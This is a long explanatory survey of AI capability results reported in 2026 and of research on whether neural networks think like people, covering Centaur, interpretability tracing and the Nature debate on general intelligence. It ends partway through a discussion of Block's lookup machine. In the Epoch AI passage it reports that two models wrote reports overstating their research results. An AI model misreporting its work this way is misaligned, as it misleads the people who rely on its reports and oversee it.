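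Nobody can yet read the proof in any normal sense, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks, found no errors, and started writing a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. The second draft of the guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. So far, mathematicians can learn from the proof that the result is true, but not why, which is what they usually want from a proof.

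### Physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built *TheoPhysEval* by asking specialists for the hardest problems they could supply in their own areas of theoretical physics. The answers had to be unpublished, easy to check and impossible to guess. The 50 problems range from fluids to black holes. A world expert in the right area could typically solve one in a day or less, while experts in neighbouring areas would need much longer.

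GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two models with downloadable weights solved 27 and 21. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between models mean little.

Astra missed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other model solved it either, and the expected answer did not strictly follow the question's terms. Astra had at first seemed to make more mistakes, but when the specialists rechecked the disputed problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and saw that Astra's answers were right.

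One problem, for example, asked for a property of a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper had calculated the same property in five dimensions, so the solver had to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve the new ones numerically. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker models found the right formulas but didn't adapt them, so they gave an answer for five dimensions instead of four.

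Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as turning the crank, in which a known method gives a new result. They report that Astra matches world experts at this and has more breadth than any one person, since few physicists would even know the vocabulary of most of the 50 problems. But a physicist also has to choose a question worth asking, turn it into something that can be calculated, and, when it proves too hard, swap it for an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents are poor at switching direction like this and tend to propose problems that dwell on details people find dull. They admit that this is an impression and not a measurement, but it fits the fact that by October 2026 agents had produced several notable breakthroughs in mathematics and none in theoretical physics.

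*PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, grades derivations as well as final answers, because a matching number does not make an argument valid. The remaining failures included missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of a theory, and algebra slips. A test that marks only the final number would miss such errors whenever the answer happened to be right, though the answers in *TheoPhysEval* are hard to reach by luck.

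### Forecasting

Forecasting rules out contamination, where a model has seen the answers in its training data, more reliably than an exam can, because the events being predicted have not happened yet. The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems ("bots") with professional forecasters on questions about politics, business and other public events.

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The p-value for the latest gap is 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 94% of the time. These questions therefore could not show which team was better, though this does not prove that the teams are equally good.

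The best individual forecasters were still professionals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than a team of the best ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points, so a bot picked at random is unlikely to match the headline result.

In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone, a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 people. That put it in the top 3%, but most of the people it beat had answered few of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* also compares it with the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and it was 33rd among those too. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the same contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with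 Preseen, and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. They finished first and second when it ended in September, AFP reported, the first time an AI had won.

A third comparison gives a similar result but weaker support. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put AI level with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. Some ForecastBench questions include the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and that price is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the forecasters' results with the price they were given. No forecaster reliably beat it, and 442 did worse. The superforecasters'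 median and an AI system called Cassi came closest to beating it, so parity on those questions means that both stayed near a publicly available price.

### Inventing and doing research

So far, models that can prove new theorems do some parts of AI research much better than others, even though the work is mostly mathematics and programming.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods.

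In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Both studies are very small, since one covered two questions and the other only one training method. The failures also came from particular models in a year when a few months often made the difference, as the summer attempt on the Riemann hypothesis shows. Still, both studies and the physicists' complaint point to the same weakness. The agents could run the experiments and write the code, but they were worse at finding the idea and at noticing that their work was not good enough.

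### Offices, bodies and memory

Office work combines abilities that tests usually measure separately. Someone who updates a spreadsheet after a meeting has to remember what the meeting decided, find the right file, recognise what is on the screen and know when to ask. GPT-5's profile had gaps in several of these abilities. It scored zero for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. It also scored zero for visual reasoning, a weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues believe holds agents back when they use complicated software.

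Models have improved since, but performance on clean tasks still overstates performance at work. One sign is that Naam found test-based estimates to be more than 30 times too high when compared with companies' own usage data. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester credits GPT-6 Astra with about as much as anyone does, but concedes that today's models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up the shared background that a colleague does. This is an opinion, not a test result, but it comes from a firm arguing the opposite case.

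The ten-part profile deliberately leaves out physical skill. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured some physical skill in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* It gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is remarkable for a program trained mainly on text, but failing about two in five physical tasks would be unacceptable in a human worker.

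Memory is the shortfall that would surprise a newcomer most, because computers are supposed to be good at it. A language model draws on its weights, which training has fixed, and on the text it is given. It can use both very well, but GPT-5 could not take in something new and keep it. Tests of this ability include recalling the name of a person from yesterday's conversation, or laying out a balance sheet according to a standard that colleagues agreed earlier in the week. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three kinds of memory in this part of the profile.

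Developers work around the problem by giving the model more text, or by having the harness search a database and paste in what it finds. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". Long texts take a lot of computation to process and can overload the model, and they don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A search retrieves facts but doesn't make the model any better at the job. Hendrycks and colleagues instead suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in.

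People use notebooks too, and if a model with good notes did everything that a person with a good memory does, its users would have little reason to care where the memories were kept. But some useful knowledge is hard to write down. A new employee who has dealt with the same difficult customer twenty times has learned something that would not fit in a note, while a model with fixed weights has only the notes from those earlier conversations.

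### Checkable answers and plentiful practice

Networks do best at mathematics, programming and physics calculations. In these fields a computer can often check the answer, so developers can use reinforcement learning without paying people to grade every attempt, and there is an enormous amount of material to practise on. In *TheoPhysEval*, Astra and Opus each solved 46 of the 50 problems without web access, although many depended on formulas from specialist papers. The models had evidently memorised much of the literature.

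Whether answers can be checked and practice is plentiful explains much, though perhaps not all, of where networks match people and where they fall short. Networks are better at solving physics problems than at choosing them, since no program can score whether a question is interesting. The same explanation may also apply to the poor writing in the First Proof answers. Models are trained on plenty of well-written mathematics, but rewarding them for correct proofs does nothing to improve their explanations.

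Conversation fits this pattern less well, because small talk has no correct reply, yet a network still fooled most interrogators in five-minute chats. Practice without checked answers seems to be enough when the aim is to sound like the people who wrote the training text.

Forecasting fits this pattern only in part. Every forecast can eventually be checked, but that can take months, and there are far fewer forecasting questions than mathematics problems. The bots still improved quickly. De Neufville thinks they now reason through a question much as a skilled forecaster would, which suggests that some of what a model learns on easily checked problems carries over to others. If so, abilities may appear first in areas where answers are easy to check and then spread to other areas.

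Epoch AI's experiment is a harder case, because a training method is easy to check by training a network with it and measuring the result. The models had that measurement and still got only a small part of the way. The cost of each check probably matters here. A model can try thousands of proof steps for a few dollars, while every new training method needs an experiment. Predictions of where networks will do well should therefore consider how many attempts a developer can afford to check, as well as whether checking is possible.

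No version of the explanation accounts for GPT-5's failure on memory. A developer could easily check whether a model can repeat an address it heard that morning, and could generate unlimited practice questions. GPT-5 failed because a conversation doesn't change its weights. More practice of this kind would have made it better at using an address in its context, but it would still have lost the address by the next day unless the harness had saved it.

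## How to tell whether a network thinks the way people do

When a person forgets an address they heard that morning, the memory has usually faded. GPT-5 can't recall the address because it never stored it. A person and a network can fail or succeed at the same task for different reasons, so a test score can't show whether the network thinks like a person.

Besides measuring how well a network performs, researchers examine it in four ways. They test whether it can predict people's choices, including the bad ones, and they compare its internal activity with recordings of the brain. They also trace the steps of its calculations and study how it learns.

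### Predicting people's choices and mistakes

Mistakes reveal more about a method than right answers do, because every sound method leads to the same right answers. A pupil who writes that 36 + 59 is 85 probably forgot to carry the 1, and a program that predicts this mistake may have captured something about how pupils add.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried this on a large scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The data cover 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. In one experiment, the text describes two slot machines, B and C, then lists which machine the participant chose each time and how many points it gave. Centaur learned to predict each choice from the text before it.

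The score for each prediction is the negative log-likelihood:

score = −log(probability the model gave to the person's actual choice)

Lower is better. A model that gives two options a 50% chance each scores 0.69. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training, and with existing psychological models designed for particular types of task:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological models |
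|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar experiment, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The top row covers the 10% of participants whose choices Binz and colleagues kept out of training. A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the psychological models. Centaur predicted better than they did in all but one of the experiments that had a psychological model to compare. The seven-point lead is more impressive than it sounds, because people are partly unpredictable and no model could get close to 100%.

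The other rows use experiments that were not in the training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets but kept the same underlying choices. Another tested logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, the Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack said that no earlier model had handled so many kinds of task the way a human participant does.

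### What Centaur's predictions depend on

People's choices follow patterns that have little to do with the task. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times will often press it again. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) argues that much of Centaur's advantage over psychological models comes from such patterns. Centaur beat those models even when Xie and Zhu gave it no task, and it did poorly on other tasks once they removed the earlier choices.

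Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. They deleted the instructions in one version, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J in another, and deleted everything except the participant's key presses in a third. Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading order, and on two of the four with only the key presses. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

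The result with only the key presses is good evidence that Centaur can predict much of what people do from patterns in the sequence. The other two results are weaker. Without the instructions, the text of one task still said that a tree had level 4 leafiness, that the participant had refused to plant it and that planting it would have earned 50 points, which is enough to work out the task. The order to output J appeared above a record of a participant who was not obeying it. Centaur is meant to predict what that participant will do, and the best prediction is that they will keep ignoring the order.

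Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that a test of four tasks did not refute the wider programme but was enough to shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions when the article came out.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data. To test how much the models relied on patterns in the participants' choices, they replaced what the participants saw, and the feedback they received, with generic placeholders in 27 experiments. They kept the earlier choices and the layout of the text. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than guessing. Patterns in the choices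 therefore cannot explain most of these models' success, and Centaur learned from the same data in much the same way.

Oh and Gobet also compared the 14 models with the best ordinary language model in the study, which had no training on the human data. All 14 beat it on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 experiments from outside the training data. Training on human choices seems to help mostly with experiments like those in the training set.

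### Playing alone

Predicting somebody's next move is easier than behaving like them. For example, one slot machine might pay out 80% of the time and another 20%, with the rates swapping halfway through without warning. People mostly stick with one machine and switch a few rounds after the swap. A model that always predicts they will repeat their last choice will be right on nearly every round. If the same model played alone, it would stay forever with the machine it chose first.

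Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play this game by feeding its own choices back to it. In some runs it never switched machines. Ordinary Llama adapted better, even though Centaur had been better at predicting another player's moves. That player was a simple learning program, not a person, so the test shows only that a model that predicts moves better may not play better.

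Another game in the study used human data from participants who had either one or six free choices between two machines. People explore more when they have six, because they will have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing this game alone, earned about as much as people (54.12 points, against 52.78 for people) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not respond to the number of remaining choices, or improve over the six choices, as people do. Both reports can be right, because a model can match people's average earnings without matching their pattern of play.

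Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested how people and models respond when a small change in wording greatly changes the meaning. They asked 374 Americans and several models, including Centaur, to rate how ethical 30 actions were, from −4 to +4. In one example, a person cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", which the researchers changed to "to shave him". The average human rating for that action rose from −2.94 to 0.48. Across all 30 actions, the correlation between Centaur's ratings and people's was 0.99 for the original wording and 0.61 for the altered wording. The changes in wording moved human ratings by an average of 2.20 points and Centaur's by 1.25.

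Some altered actions were very strange, such as rescuing a tree from a kitten, and people disagreed more about them, which would lower any correlation. But the changes still affected people's responses much more than Centaur's. Ordinary Llama did about as well as Centaur, so training on ten million human choices did not help here.

Centaur also lacks human limits on memory and reaction time. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (Science, 2025) reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people can usually remember about seven. They could also get it to give reaction times of one millisecond, which is too fast for any human nervous system. Centaur could badly mislead a psychologist who used it to plan a memory experiment.

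### From prediction to explanation

Bowers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that psychologists want to explain behavior, and that predicting it successfully does not explain it. Even if a model with 70 billion weights imitated people perfectly, the weights would not explain why people chose machine B.

Binz and colleagues show how predictions can lead to explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used a language model to generate a possible rule, in which people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A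 revised rule that combines the count with the experts' reliability fitted the data as well as Centaur and is easy to understand.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea and came closest to answering the critics. The team includes several of Centaur's developers and Strittmatter, who had worked on the critical study by Namazova and colleagues. They built a system in which language models propose rival theories of how people choose between products, design experiments to distinguish them, and rewrite whichever theory does worse. Centaur took the place of human participants for 25 rounds.

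In the better of the two final theories, people start with the most reliable rating and stop there if the products differ enough on it. If the products don't differ enough on any rating, people weigh all the ratings together. On ten experiments with real people, the theory's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two textbook rules. Theories the system had found by experimenting on people instead of Centaur had an error of 0.018, but they had the advantage of coming from those same ten experiments.

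The result shows that an imperfect imitation can still suggest a good theory, because Centaur only has to be right about the differences between competing theories. But the result comes from a single run on a task close to Centaur's training data. The task also had no feedback, and earlier choices did not affect later ones, so the weaknesses that Namazova and colleagues found could not appear. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend returning to human participants when an experiment moves away from the training data.

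### Comparing a network's activity with the brain

If a network works as people do, its internal activity might resemble theirs. The usual comparison starts with people doing a task in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow that follow brain activity by a few seconds. The researcher gives the network the same task as text and saves the numbers that the units in one layer produce at each moment. A regression then looks for a weighted sum of those numbers that gives the signal in one region of the brain:

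predicted signal = w₁ × unit₁ + w₂ × unit₂ + … + constant

A single layer of Llama 3.1 70B produces 8,192 numbers at a time, while an experiment may record only a few hundred moments per person. With so many weights to adjust, the formula could fit any signal perfectly, even noise. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty for large weights and fit the formula on only part of the recordings. They then use it to predict the rest and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual signal. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relation. Because scans are noisy, researchers may also estimate the best score any model could reach, known as the noise ceiling.

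Binz and colleagues tested how well the internal activity of two models, Centaur and Llama, predicted brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in an experiment. They fitted a separate regression for each person and each brain region. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer they compared, even though Centaur was trained only on behaviour. The correlations were roughly between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so even 0.4 leaves 84% unexplained.

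In another dataset, five people read 1,000 short sentences in the scanner. Centaur's correlations were higher than Llama's by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the difference was not significant at any single layer. Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to check that training on psychology experiments had not made the match worse. The data support that conclusion but are poor evidence that the training improved the match.

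A good fit also doesn't show how the brain and the network use the information they share. In the choice experiment, participants learned after each round whether they had won. Parts of the brain respond strongly to winning, and a network that has just processed a description of a win also encodes it. The regression can find that information among the network's thousands of numbers and predict activity in those parts of the brain well, even if the network chooses by a completely different method.

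Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which agree on the time but have nothing in common inside. A regression would still predict the digits from the positions of the hands almost perfectly. Researchers try to guard against misleading matches by running the same regression on a network with random weights, as Binz and colleagues did. This shows how much of the fit occurs without training, but it can't rule out that two trained systems carry the same information and use it differently.

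Gao and colleagues (2025), cited by Oh and Gobet, found that among models that have had only pre-training, the match with brain responses improves steadily with size. This may be because larger models are more like brains, or only because they give the regression more variables with which to fit the brain data.

The same dispute arose earlier over networks that recognise objects. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues complained that such networks account for almost no findings in psychology, and wanted researchers to test the networks against specific findings. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) replied that deep networks give psychology a general framework that can cover the whole mind without neglecting individual findings. Both sides could agree on experiments in which two theories predict different signals, because a good fit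 for one theory then counts against the other.

### Tracing how a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by tracing the network's calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual units are hard to interpret because one unit may respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second, more readable network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using "features", patterns of activity that each tend to stand for one thing. They mapped which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. To check a map, they suppressed or boosted features in the original model and watched whether its output changed as the map predicted.

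Pupils learn to add 36 and 59 from right to left. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude used two sets of features at the same time. One computed that the total was about 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the total must end in 5. Claude answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1, but the map showed no such step. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had separately learned to add by getting better at predicting the right number. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about that method. The same is true of people to some extent, since many people who can ride a bicycle would give a wrong account of how they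 steer it.

Claude doesn't add by the method taught in schools, but adults adding in their heads don't always use that method either. To add 36 and 59, many would round 59 up to 60, add it to 36 and take away 1. Tracing shows in detail how Claude does the sum, but nobody can map a person's steps in the same detail. Psychologists have to infer human methods from evidence such as response times and typical mistakes.

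The features that handled numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active in very different texts, such as lists of references where Claude had to work out the year of a journal volume. This counts against the idea that Claude had memorised the answer to the sum.

Tracing has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful map covers only part of the calculation, and its features belong to the substitute network, which doesn't reproduce the original exactly. Tracing a short prompt could take hours, while a modern agent may produce many thousands of words in a single task.

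Two leading teams have since lowered their aims. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his group had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models, in favour of work it could test on current ones. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that his team would concentrate on safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. His team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, but he does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, tracing can show that a network uses a particular method for a particular problem, but not whether the network as a whole thinks like a person.

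### Recombining known parts

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn built an influential argument against neural networks on this observation. They argued that people can recombine ideas because thoughts have parts, much as sentences have words, and the mind applies rules to those parts. A network has only units and connections. Someone could build one that handled the first sentence but not the second, so the network design doesn't explain why people always seem to manage both. If a network did reliably manage both, they thought it would just be another way to build a rule-following machine.

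For a long time, experiments supported them. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The networks also learned "jump", but only by itself, and they nearly always failed when given "jump twice".

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) describes a network that could do much better. Lake and Baroni tested it with made-up words. Someone who learns that "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "dax fep" means red red red can guess that "wif fep" means green green green. The network was the same general type as a language model, but much smaller. It did better because it practised on a long series of small invented languages, each giving the words different meanings, so memorising the words was useless and it had to learn how to recombine them.

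People answered correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4% on a language new to both. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating word by word and ignoring how "fep" changes the word before it. These shared mistakes are less impressive than they sound, because Lake and Baroni had included typical human mistakes in the training examples.

The experiment disproves the claim that a neural network cannot recombine parts reliably without built-in rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about explanation is harder to answer. The network recombined words because it had practised doing so, and it failed on kinds of recombination it had not practised, such as producing longer sequences. Children do not practise on thousands of invented languages. Ordinary life might give them equivalent practice, since they constantly come across old words in new sentences, but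 the experiment did not test this.

### How much practice a learner needs

Children learn to speak from surprisingly little language. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Alex Warstadt and colleagues put the amount at under 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model behind Centaur, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words:

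11 trillion ÷ 100 million = 110,000

At the child's pace, it would take more than a million years to hear that much.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. Llama learned several languages and a vast number of facts that no 13-year-old knows. A child also learns by seeing and touching things and by asking questions. And learning a language's grammar doesn't seem to require trillions of words. Warstadt and colleagues held a competition to train the best network on no more than 100 million words, and the winning entries outperformed some models trained on trillions. The tests covered grammar and some simple language tasks, but not the broad knowledge and reasoning people expect from a chatbot.

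Children are born with brains that evolution has prepared for learning, so one possible defence is that pre-training corresponds to evolution as well as to childhood. But the human genome has only about three billion letters, most of which have nothing to do with the brain, so it could not pass on anything like the contents of 11 trillion words. Evolution must mostly supply a good way of learning.

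Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) argued in *Building machines that learn and think like people* that people learn by building models of what causes what, whereas the networks of the time mostly learned to recognise patterns. Infants already expect objects to be solid and to go on existing when out of sight, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can therefore guess that the character on the screen is trying to get something, and quickly work out which objects are good and which are bad.

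That contrast has become less sharp. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the typical successful player, the sort of quick learning that Lake and colleagues found missing in 2017. Networks can now learn some new tasks from very little experience, but only after pre-training on far more text than anyone could read, whereas people learn new tasks quickly with much less prior training.

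### What "emulates human cognition" can mean

Lake and colleagues distinguish AI built to emulate human cognition from AI built only to work well, and they do not object to the second kind. Most leading models are of that kind. Their developers reward correct answers rather than humanlike ones, which may be making the models less like people. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 finding by Binz and colleagues that the training after pre-training makes language models worse at matching human behaviour, whatever their size or family.

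In its weakest sense, "emulates human cognition" means that a model's output matches people's choices in certain experiments. Centaur does this well when the experiments resemble its training data. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls the result a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur has only ever done one task, continuing a text while the story changes, rather than 160 different ones. This argument may be too strong, because similar reasoning would apply to people. A person who took part in all 160 experiments at a computer would only have looked at a screen and pressed keys, but nobody would conclude that they had used only one mental ability.

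A model that emulates people in a stronger sense would behave like them on its own. It would forget long strings of digits, switch machines when one stopped paying out, and distinguish shaming a man from shaving him. Centaur does not meet this standard, but the evidence does not rule out a later model that does.

In the strongest sense, a network thinks the way people do only if it follows the same internal steps, and perhaps learns them in a similar way. No network has met this standard, and researchers don't know enough about the steps in human thinking to recognise one that had. A network can still be useful without meeting it. Oh and Gobet, for example, don't regard their models as theories of the mind. They use them to estimate how predictable people's choices are, so that psychologists can tell how much of that predictability a theory still fails to explain.

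A network can think like people in one of these senses but not in another, even on one short sum. Claude gave the answer and the explanation that a good pupil would give, but it had not used the method it described.

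## Whether the results amount to human-level intelligence

Claude gets sums right by a method that no school teaches. This raises the question of whether a program that does what people do, but in a different way, is as intelligent as they are. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature*, argues that the method doesn't matter and that language models already have general intelligence.

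### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This takes breadth, which means ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It also takes depth, which means doing well in those areas and not just dabbling. They set no exact threshold, because they think any threshold would be arbitrary, and rely on clear cases instead. Humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

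1. People have general intelligence.
2. We don't look inside other people's heads to check this. We infer it from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, because it best explains what they do.
3. The same kind of evidence should count for a machine as much as it does for a person.
4. Language models now supply this evidence, and more of it than we ask of most individuals.
5. So language models have general intelligence.

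The fourth premise rests on test results like those in the earlier sections. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, Chen and colleagues sort such evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second, which they judged the best models had reached, includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent creative work. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Some later results in mathematics, such as the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, arguably belong in the third tier, but the argument does not depend on them because most people never make a revolutionary discovery either.

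### What general intelligence does not require

Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or abilities beyond those of any human. They use these points to answer several common objections. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Models learn from far more text than a child hears, but Chen and colleagues note that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was not thought less intelligent for it.

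Daniel Story raises a good objection to the reply about bodies in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then say that expecting control of a body is biased towards humans. They could answer that moving a hand is not a cognitive task, but that answer depends heavily on which tasks count as cognitive, and they do not say how to decide.

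They concede that current models do not form independent goals or start anything unprompted, and that even programming agents typically wait for a user to give them a task. But they argue that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, not for intelligence. They say people would still have called the Oracle of Delphi intelligent if it had answered every question accurately, but only when asked.

Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, found this argument hasty. If general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to reach them, the Oracle would lack it, however good its answers were. The example shows that something without goals could be intelligent, but Chen and colleagues also needed to argue that *general* intelligence does not require goals. Whether AI agents have goals of their own is a separate question.

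### Performance without understanding

In *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a reply later published in *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues mistake good test results for intelligence. The longer version, which Marcus posted as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, gives an example from the 1960s. Psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but few would conclude that they could reason about people.

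Marcus and his co-authors also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even if the text described the evidence as uncertain. An essay in Tech Policy Press, *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought*, describes intelligence as partly an impulse to produce and resolve doubt, and the models in the experiment seemed to lack that impulse.

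Chen and colleagues would reply that people can verify understanding in others only through what they say and do. The news experiment helps their case, because the difference appeared in the models' answers. A tester could repeat it with newer models to see whether they now hesitate.

Marcus and his co-authors made other claims that can be tested, and later results have weakened some of them. In early 2026 they wrote that models struggled with long tasks, and that the models' solutions to open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list showed skill in recombining known techniques more than real novelty. GPT-6 Astra now completes about half of the software tasks that take people a week, and AI has settled a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Marcus and his co-authors also complained that models depend on people to set up and correct the work. That claim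 has held up better, since experts steered Claude for months towards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) wrote that language models can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen, and that there was no reason to expect original proofs from them. Within months they had produced hundreds. The theory could be saved by calling those proofs interpolation too, but it would then predict nothing. Another commenter pointed out that "interpolation" is hard to apply to a large network. When data have very many dimensions, almost every new input falls outside the range of the old ones.

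What tests cannot settle is the general claim that a system might perform perfectly and still understand nothing.

### Block's machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block gave the sharpest version of that claim in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keep the ones in which the second speaker's replies make sense, and store them in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

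This machine would hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the credit would go to the programmer who thought of it.

Nobody could build the list. Block supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

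(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

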